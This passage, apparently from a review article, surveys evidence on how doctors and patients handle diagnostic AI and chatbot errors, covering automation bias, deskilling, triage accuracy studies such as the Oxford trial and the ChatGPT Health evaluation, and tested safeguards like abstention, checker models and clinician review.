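The frequency of planted errors may also change how doctors behave. A doctor who finds a mistake in the second case will probably read the third more carefully, while one whose AI has been right for a month may stop checking. Qazi's trials could therefore underestimate automation bias in a clinic. They could also overestimate it if the planted errors were more persuasive than those a model usually makes.

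Chanda and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model's own errors. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them the answers from CORA. This system searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly old open model. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

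The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where they had been right and CORA was wrong, and accepted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they had been wrong and it was right.

In this study, doctors lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The published counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so a doctor who copied every answer would have scored above the group's average. Medical Economics calls the reluctance to follow better advice "algorithm aversion" and reports that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. It also appeared in Kenya, where clinical officers often disregarded valid alerts. Warning doctors only about automation bias could make this problem worse.

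The citations seem to have strongly influenced which errors the doctors caught. Doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct, and doctors didn't reliably see the difference. However, the numbers are small, and the study didn't randomly assign citation quality. Doctors who were already unsure may have been quicker to see support in a passage.

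Doctors may also agree with a wrong AI because they would have made the same mistake anyway. In the copilot trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, the AI also produced suggestions in consultations where doctors couldn't see them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who couldn't. Seeing the suggestion can therefore account for only about 17 percentage points of the 57%, and even that difference could be due to chance.

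Doctors seem more likely to follow the AI if they see its answer before forming their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports this for both physicians and laypeople, with particularly strong deference when an LLM's explanation came first. The trial by Everett and colleagues could hardly test this because its AI was mostly correct.

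Errors of omission are harder to catch, since there is no wrong statement to question. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read mammograms with and without an AI that marks suspicious areas. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. A chatbot's list of diagnoses could have the same effect if it leaves out the correct one, such as angina, though no trial of diagnostic dialogue has measured this separately.

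### What clinics have recorded

There is little evidence from real clinics on how often doctors catch the AI's errors, because researchers must first establish when the AI was wrong. Tao and colleagues compared specialists' notes, but their study doesn't settle the question because they didn't examine the incorrect chatbot reports separately.

More worryingly, the Kenyan officers were more willing to adopt harmful suggestions than helpful ones. Perhaps the harmful suggestions more often matched what the officers already wanted to do, in which case the AI would have reinforced their mistakes rather than caused them.

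Doctors can use a poor tool for a long time without recognising how poor it is, as an older system shows. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is not an LLM, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they could recognise individual false alarms but could not see the overall rate, and the missed cases produced no alert.

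### Could doctors lose the skill to notice?

A doctor needs diagnostic skill to catch an AI's mistakes, and long use of AI might weaken it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* sets out three versions of this concern, which Berzin and Topol introduced. Deskilling means a clinician loses an ability they already have. Never-skilling means a trainee never develops the ability because the AI does the work, and mis-skilling means learning the AI's mistakes.

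The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where an AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so differences in the patients or the season could partly explain the drop.

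A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Among the less experienced endoscopists, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was not clearly higher than the first. Among experienced endoscopists, the rate stayed at 27% to 28% throughout.

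The two results may be compatible. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Training with AI may help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists.

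None of this evidence comes from diagnostic dialogue. Watching a screen for polyps depends on attention, which could lapse and recover within weeks. Taking a history and thinking of possible diagnoses are different skills, and doctors may lose them more slowly or find them harder to regain. The closest evidence from an LLM is mildly encouraging. Kenyan clinical officers with AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts as the months passed, but they still had the tool, so this doesn't show how they would perform without it.

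Students are probably at greater risk than experienced doctors, since they have less skill of their own. The students in the rheumatology trial scored far better with ChatGPT, but those scores don't show how much they had learned. A medical school could test this by giving the same students new cases a few months later, without the AI.

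## What goes wrong when patients consult a chatbot without a clinician?

People who consult a chatbot on their own often settle on the wrong diagnosis, even when the model could have named the right one. They leave out a symptom needed for the diagnosis, or they choose another condition when the model lists the right one. A doctor who uses an AI can examine the patient and overrule the AI, but a patient at home has little besides the conversation to go on. A clinic may not learn of the mistake until the patient gets worse.

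KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 25% said they used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

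Clinics see only some of the consequences. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* describes a KFF poll in which about 42% of people who had asked an AI about their physical health never followed up with a professional. Many of them probably had a minor illness, such as a cold, and didn't need to, but others may have stayed away because of the cost. In a survey that HealthDay covered, 27% of recent users said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they couldn't.

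Patients who do come in may not mention the chatbot, and a doctor can't correct a diagnosis without knowing that the patient has it in mind. Particle.news' *One-Third of U.S. Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that the appointment booking company Zocdoc found that 23% of patients had hidden their use of AI. In the same Zocdoc report, 83% of clinicians said they had corrected errors that came from AI, and 63% said this made appointments longer. These figures are weak evidence because they come from a company's own survey.

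### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on how people fare alone with a chatbot comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice.

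A choice of care counted as correct if it matched the three doctors' unanimous answer. A condition counted as correct if it was on a list compiled by four other doctors. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group, with at most two per person.

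When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named conditions correctly in an average of 94.9% of cases but identified the right level of care in only 56.3%.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when chatting with a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
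| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Whichever model they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of a little under half. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

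### Where the information got lost

The models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants then named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their written answers. The larger drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to raise anything else. The bus driver could easily do the same by asking which antacid works fastest.

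The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though the participants lived in the UK.

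In the most alarming example, two participants used very similar words to describe a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from their own conversation that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the conditions the models suggested. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

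Tests without human users did not reveal these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on relevant exam questions while its users scored below 20%. When the researchers used another LLM to play the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. These results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Developers who test health chatbots on simulated patients may therefore miss the most important problems.

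### Would the result hold today?

The participants weren't ill. They were given invented scenarios and earned £2.25 whatever they answered. Someone with real chest tightness has more reason to describe it carefully and can check whether it eases when they sit down, while a participant can only reread the page. But a real patient may also be frightened, in pain or keen to hear that nothing is wrong. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters more.

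The age of the models is a bigger concern, because the trial ran between August and October 2024. OpenAI says it has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions. That could help patients who don't know which symptoms matter. Improving the models' medical knowledge would probably help less, since the 2024 models already had information about the relevant conditions.

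The SymptomAI study gives some support to this view. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) reports that, in the study's conversations with lay users about their symptoms, the differential diagnosis was more accurate when the AI actively interviewed users than when users led the conversation. Better questions would still not ensure that people pick the right condition from the answer. Researchers would need to repeat the Oxford trial with current models to find out whether people do.

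### Too little urgency, or too much

For a patient at home, choosing the right level of care often matters more than naming the disease. If the bus driver believes he has a strained muscle but calls an ambulance when the pain gets worse, the wrong diagnosis may do little harm. Under-triage, which is advice to seek less urgent care than he needs, could leave him at home with a heart attack. Over-triage would cost him a day's wages and take up a place in the emergency department.

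A tool can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. Suppose 10,000 people consult a chatbot and 100 of them have an emergency. The tool's *sensitivity* is the share of emergencies it recognises, and its *specificity* is the share of other cases it correctly does not send to urgent care. The table compares two hypothetical settings of the same tool.

| | 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 70% specificity |
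|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Others sent to urgent care needlessly, out of 9,900 | 1,980 | 2,970 |
| Share of those sent who have an emergency | 4.3% | 3.1% |

The more cautious setting catches five more emergencies but leads to 990 more unnecessary visits. That may be justified if the emergencies are heart attacks, but a clinic with one doctor on duty could hardly cope with the extra visits.

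Verily, a health technology company, set limits for both kinds of error before it tested its Personal Health Assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An LLM simulated the patient in 772 made-up cases, and a panel of physicians judged how urgent each case was. To pass, the tool had to have the entire 95% confidence interval for each error rate fall below the limit.

| Error | Result | 95% interval | Limit |
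|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases under-triaged | 28 of 406 (6.9%) | 4.6% to 9.8% | 5% |
| Nonurgent cases under-triaged | 56 of 305 (18.4%) | 14.2% to 23.2% | 15% |
| Cases over-triaged | 40 of 364 (11.0%) | 8.0% to 14.7% | 30% |

The tool exceeded both limits for under-triage but stayed well within the limit for over-triage. Verily could presumably make it more cautious without exceeding the over-triage limit. Patwardhan, who works at Verily, concludes that the product needs refinement and a study with real users.

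Most of the missed urgent cases were ones the doctors disagreed about. The tool under-triaged only 3 of the 312 cases that all five physicians agreed were urgent, but it missed 25 of the other 94 urgent cases, or more than a quarter. Patients with unclear symptoms probably need advice most, and the tool was weakest with them. Its results with real patients could be worse still, given how much better simulated patients did than human participants in the Oxford trial.

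### ChatGPT Health and the four emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records and fitness apps, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York had tested its triage advice for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes and presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to emergencies, advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 83 of 128 responses (65%) to cases that needed only home care, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

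The 52% figure comes from only four vignettes. They covered a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it did not under-triage any case in 128 responses.

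In borderline cases, the recommendation also shifted in 13.3% of responses when the vignette included reassurance from family or friends, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. Thirty of the 32 shifted responses stayed within the range that the doctors considered acceptable, so this was a smaller problem than the missed emergencies. Still, a patient whose wife thinks his symptoms are only heartburn might get less urgent advice.

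Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that a banner offering a suicide crisis line appeared unpredictably. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access. The objection has some force because the test required the system to answer with one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions.

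Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these rules matter. They ran the standard version of each vignette through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged the patient in 17% of responses with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. With the same rewritten vignettes, the rate was 21% when the models had to answer with a single letter.

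The 50% figure makes the advice look worse than it was. Every response counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, but graders recorded this as care within 24 to 48 hours because the scale had no same-day option. About 60% of all free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most of them safe and didn't agree that the asthma vignette was a clear emergency.

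The two studies show a weakness with illnesses that may be getting worse but don't yet look dramatic. In every format, most responses to the asthma vignette without test results recommended less than emergency care. The studies don't support the broader claim that chatbots miss half of all emergencies. Conditional advice also depends on the patient being able to follow it. A doctor who tells someone to come in if a reading is high can call later to ask about it, while a chatbot usually has to wait for the patient to write again.

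Tests in other fields have found lower rates of under-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 5.5% of responses to psychiatric emergencies under-triaged the patient, in every case by advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The chatbots often recognised severe deterioration but gave less urgent advice because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems and found large differences between them.

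| Cases | System | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| The same four vignettes, standard version | Six other models | 17% to 50%, depending on format |
| Psychiatric emergencies | 15 chatbots | 23 of 415 (5.5%) |
| High-risk breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| High-risk breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) |
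| High-risk breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) |

Only the last three rows compare systems on the same questions. The choice of cases and the scoring could account for much of the difference between the other rows.

### Can patients tell good advice from bad?

In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. But KFF found that most users felt confident they could tell true health information from false, and suggests this may be why few of them check it with a doctor or another source.

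In the Oxford trial, participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the model's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but models can sound just as confident about wrong diagnoses. Some participants did steer the conversation away from a model's mistakes, so people without medical training can catch certain errors.

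Experience may not teach people to be more careful. In the invented example with 90% sensitivity, 7,930 people receive advice that they don't need urgent care, and ten of them have an emergency. The advice is correct 99.9% of the time. A user could follow it for years without a bad outcome and reasonably conclude that it is safe, although the tool misses one emergency in ten.

### Reports of harm

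Axios reported in January 2026 that OpenAI faced several lawsuits from people who say their relatives harmed or killed themselves after interacting with ChatGPT. These allegations concern the effect of conversations on people in distress rather than a wrong diagnosis.

Individual cases can show how a chatbot might cause harm, but not how often it does. If one in a million of ChatGPT's daily health users came to serious harm, there would be about 40 cases a day. With that many users, there could also be many stories of rescue. Bean and colleagues cite a news report that ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Neither kind of story shows what would have happened without the chatbot. A man who delays treatment after a reassuring answer might also have delayed it after a web search, or without asking anyone.

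Published cases are also a biased sample. Doctors are more likely to write up a patient who consulted a chatbot and arrived too late than one who arrived in time because of a chatbot's advice. If a patient dies at home, his doctors may never learn that he had asked a chatbot.

### When the advice helps

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health care. The researchers looked at the care patients sought as well as what they intended to do, which makes the result more relevant than another set of vignettes. But the platform was built to assess symptoms, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot.

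In the Pew survey, nearly all the people who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. This is limited evidence of benefit, because someone who was falsely reassured may also find the information helpful. Users also ask about more than diagnosis. In the same survey, 20% of adults said they used chatbots to understand laboratory results and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. A wrong answer is probably less dangerous in these cases, since a clinician is already involved.

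For people who can't afford a doctor, the alternative to a chatbot is often a web search or no advice at all. The Oxford trial made roughly this comparison and found that chatbots offered no advantage in choosing the level of care. The Mount Sinai researchers still don't advise people to give up AI health tools, but in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they recommend that people with worsening or worrying symptoms, including chest pain and shortness of breath, seek medical care directly instead of relying only on a chatbot. By that standard, the bus driver should call his doctor about the tightness in his chest, regardless of the chatbot's answer.

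## Which safeguards have been tested, and how much do they help?

Researchers have tested safeguards at almost every stage of a consultation, and most of them prevent some errors while causing others. A system that gives no diagnosis when its confidence is low will withhold some correct ones, and a doctor who checks an AI's answers will change some that were right. There is little evidence that any safeguard prevents harm, because most tests used written cases or actors playing patients, and those with real patients didn't compare safety with and without the safeguard.

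### Choosing which patients the AI sees

The first safeguard is to keep the AI away from patients it might harm. In Boston, the clinic screened patients before AMIE interviewed them, but a chat service has to sort people as they arrive. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how the French health insurer Alan did this when it added a chatbot called Mo to a service in which members message a GP. Over three weeks in autumn 2024, Mo classified 640 of 1,566 conversations (41%) as out of scope and left them to the GPs. Some were about insurance or paperwork, and others showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to a random half of the remaining patients, and 340 of those 474 opted in.

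Such limits depend on what the clinic knows about the patient at the start. Even in Boston, two patients turned out during their chats to have problems that the study excluded. At Alan, the AI system itself selected which conversations it would handle, so a patient whose problem it misjudged at the start could have ended up talking to it. The 41% figure is the share of conversations Mo turned away, and it doesn't measure how often that was the right decision.

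Strict limits also narrow the range of patients and conversations that a good safety record covers. The patients eligible for Mo were 32 years old on average, and Alan excluded conversations with photos or documents from the study. Mo's results therefore provide little evidence about how it would perform with a 75-year-old who has four illnesses and takes many medicines.

### Rules for emergencies

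An emergency rule overrides the conversation. If the bus driver mentions chest tightness on the stairs, the software stops asking questions and tells him to get urgent care, regardless of how the model interprets the rest of his account. A fixed rule is predictable, unlike ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner. But a fixed list of phrases can't cover everything patients might write, and it may miss a description such as "like a belt done up too tight".

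Included Health, the virtual care company that is also running a trial with Google, used a classifier instead of a fixed list. The company trained it on 200 past chats to sort queries into standard, high-risk and emergency, according to its paper *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance*. Half of the company's patients had access to the assistant, which ran on GPT-4, during a pilot between June and August 2025. The classifier handled 80% of queries appropriately. It failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, though the company says the assistant still gave those patients accurate guidance and directed them to suitable care.

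Clinicians read every clinical conversation daily for seven weeks, so they could find cases the classifier had missed. That makes the 1.7% more credible, although it is still the company's own figure. The new classifier also sent 65% fewer standard-risk queries straight to human staff. Sending too many people to staff uses up time that staff need for real emergencies.

A symptom can't trigger a rule if the patient hasn't mentioned it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) listed ten "red flag" symptoms worth asking about for each of its 60 simulated cases. A version of AMIE covered 64% of them, while two groups of clinicians covered 40% and 52%. A good clinician wouldn't be expected to ask about all ten, but the gaps limit what a rule can do. If an AI brings out the decisive symptom in 80% of emergencies and the rule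 recognises it 95% of the time, the rule will work in only 76% of emergencies.

### Abstaining when unsure

A system can also decline to give a diagnosis when its evidence is weak. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even very accurate models often failed to do this on multiple-choice medical questions. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped much more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt. This change is easy to make, but it still relies on the model to select the option in the right cases.

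Models are not very good at identifying when they have enough information to make a decision. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested them on scoring systems, in which findings earn points that add up to a clinical decision. Suppose three points mean admission to hospital. A missing blood result makes no difference for a patient who already has three points, but it may determine whether a patient with two is admitted. The models were nearly perfect with complete information and less accurate when something was missing. Counting only the answers that a model itself rated as correct didn't improve its accuracy on cases where the missing information mattered.

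Abstaining also leaves the patient without a next step. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, therefore let models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and passing the case to a clinician. They took 50 synthetic cases and revealed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence, which made 200 situations. They also ran one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. Their published percentages imply these totals:

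| Qwen's final result | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The extra choices reduced the number of correct diagnoses by 27 and the number of wrong ones by only two. They prevented 14 of the original 32 errors, but at least 12 situations that had not ended in a wrong diagnosis before now did. When Qwen had all the evidence, it made fewer errors with three choices than with two. However, in half of those situations it still asked for more facts when none were left.

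Asking a well-chosen question didn't clearly help either. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the fact it had asked for, compared with 57% after a randomly chosen fact, and those diagnoses were right about 65% of the time in both cases. The requested fact may have made Qwen more willing to give a diagnosis without making it more accurate, much as AMIE's confidence rose in its unsuccessful chats. However, the difference between 68% and 57% could be due to chance.

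Yang and Wu also gave the 200 situations to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of them. A clinic that changes its model could therefore get a very different safeguard from the same prompt. Differences in settings may explain some of the disagreement, since the researchers had turned off GPT's reasoning.

Patients with less common conditions may benefit least from a system that abstains when it is unsure. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which abstention did harm for under-represented conditions even though calibration looked good on average. A system can have a small average calibration error and still be overconfident about one rare disease, so that it answers when it should abstain.

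### A second model as checker

A second model can check the first one's answer before the patient sees it. The AMIE version that Vedadi and colleagues tested was not allowed to give patients individual medical advice, because a doctor would do that later. A "guardrail agent" read each message and rewrote any that contained such advice, up to three times. An independent physician found no such advice in 90% of AMIE's consultations, compared with 92% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same rule, and 72% for doctors.

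The main model also had instructions not to give advice, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much the checker contributed. Some of the remaining cases were matters of opinion, such as a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. When three people labelled 1,309 messages from earlier AMIE chats, they agreed on only 80% of them.

Checking a diagnosis is harder than spotting advice, because the checker has to identify the right answer or detect that it can't. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) tested models as graders of clinical answers and allowed them to abstain. Physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder. The two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained, so a clinic using them would have had no sign of which grades a doctor should check.

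One safeguard is to run the same model several times and keep only the recommendations that recur. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 published cases with 21 configurations of eight models. They gave the models notes from a fictional doctor who had missed the diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps, then ran each case 20 times. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal. When the researchers kept only steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the figure fell to 5%. For moderately harmful steps, it fell from 55% to 23%.

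This filter needs 20 answers instead of one, and it can discard a good idea that appears in only a few runs. It can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Colour-coded ratings from other models, like those in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, should catch more of those mistakes.

### Handing over to a person

Designers often assume that when a system abstains or an emergency rule is triggered, the person who takes over will decide as if there had been no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each worked through written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none.

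The AI, which was not an LLM, calculated a score for each of the three conditions from the patient's X-ray, laboratory results and other data. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers would have hidden the score.

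| Treatment decisions | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores eliminated nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. When the AI didn't mention heart failure, clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that this was not what it meant. Clinicians who had used decision support before missed only slightly more treatments than they did without AI, so experience may help. But they also differed from the other clinicians in age and profession, and the study was not designed to compare the two groups.

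The researchers also chose which scores to hide by using the known diagnoses, which a clinic would not have. A real system would have to estimate which of its answers are wrong, so it would probably do worse.

Handing over a whole conversation is less ambiguous than handing over one part of a decision. At Alan, a GP could stop Mo at any moment, and Mo did not rejoin the conversation afterwards. Patients who didn't respond to the offer of Mo within 15 minutes also went to a GP. Handover requires an available GP, and Mo ran only between 9 a.m. and 11 p.m., within the hours that doctors staffed the service. A chatbot that runs overnight may be able to hand patients over only to an ambulance service.

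### The arithmetic of review

Clinician review is the safeguard that most proposals rely on, but it can make results worse because doctors sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewing doctor corrects 60% of those errors but also changes 5% of the correct answers to wrong ones. That leaves 40 of the original errors and adds 45 new ones, so 85 cases end up wrong, only 15% fewer than without review.

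In general:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and o is the share of correct answers the reviewer overturns. In the table, only one quantity changes at a time.

| | AI wrong | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 60% | 5% | 8.5% |
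| Worse AI | 20% | 60% | 5% | 12.0% |
| Better AI | 5% | 60% | 5% | 6.75% |
| Sharper reviewer | 10% | 80% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Less observant reviewer | 10% | 40% | 5% | 10.5% |
| More restrained reviewer | 10% | 60% | 2% | 5.8% |
| More interfering reviewer | 10% | 60% | 10% | 13.0% |

Overturning correct answers matters so much because the AI in the starting example gives nine correct answers for every wrong one. Review lowers the error rate only if the AI's error rate, e, is greater than o / (c + o), where c is the share of wrong answers the doctor corrects and o is the share of correct answers the doctor overturns. This threshold is 7.7% for the doctor in the starting example, so the same doctor raises the better AI's error rate from 5% to 6.75%. In practice, e also affects c and o, since a doctor who rarely finds a mistake may start to approve everything.

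The formula gives all errors equal weight. If the doctor catches missed heart attacks and the errors the doctor introduces mostly lead to an extra blood test, review may be worthwhile even if the total number of errors rises.

epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes an article in *JAMA* by Emanuel and colleagues, who argue that supervision may soon reduce accuracy in several tasks, including diagnosis. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which working together improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. Nearly all of their medical evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Their main example, the GPT-4 trial, also tested doctors who used an AI as an aid, which is a different job from checking its finished work.

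### Watching, signing off or checking afterwards

The physicians who watched AMIE in Boston could stop a chat or ask the patient a missing question right afterwards, which makes live supervision the most thorough of the three arrangements. It also takes the most physician time, because a doctor has to watch every chat and could have interviewed the patient instead.

#### Sign-off before any diagnosis

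Vedadi and colleagues designed their version of AMIE, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), to avoid this drawback. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and took the patient's history without offering a diagnosis. If a patient asked whether they might have cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. After taking the history, it wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician could later read these alongside the full transcript, edit them, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

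In the study, patient actors acted out each of the 60 scenarios once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 less experienced doctors, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same documents. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and a third set of physicians graded everything.

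Before review, g-AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to an automated grader. None of these clinicians had trained for this unusual way of working, and it probably suited the doctors least, since they normally discuss possible diagnoses as they go. The comparison is a poor guide to how well the clinicians diagnose in their own clinics.

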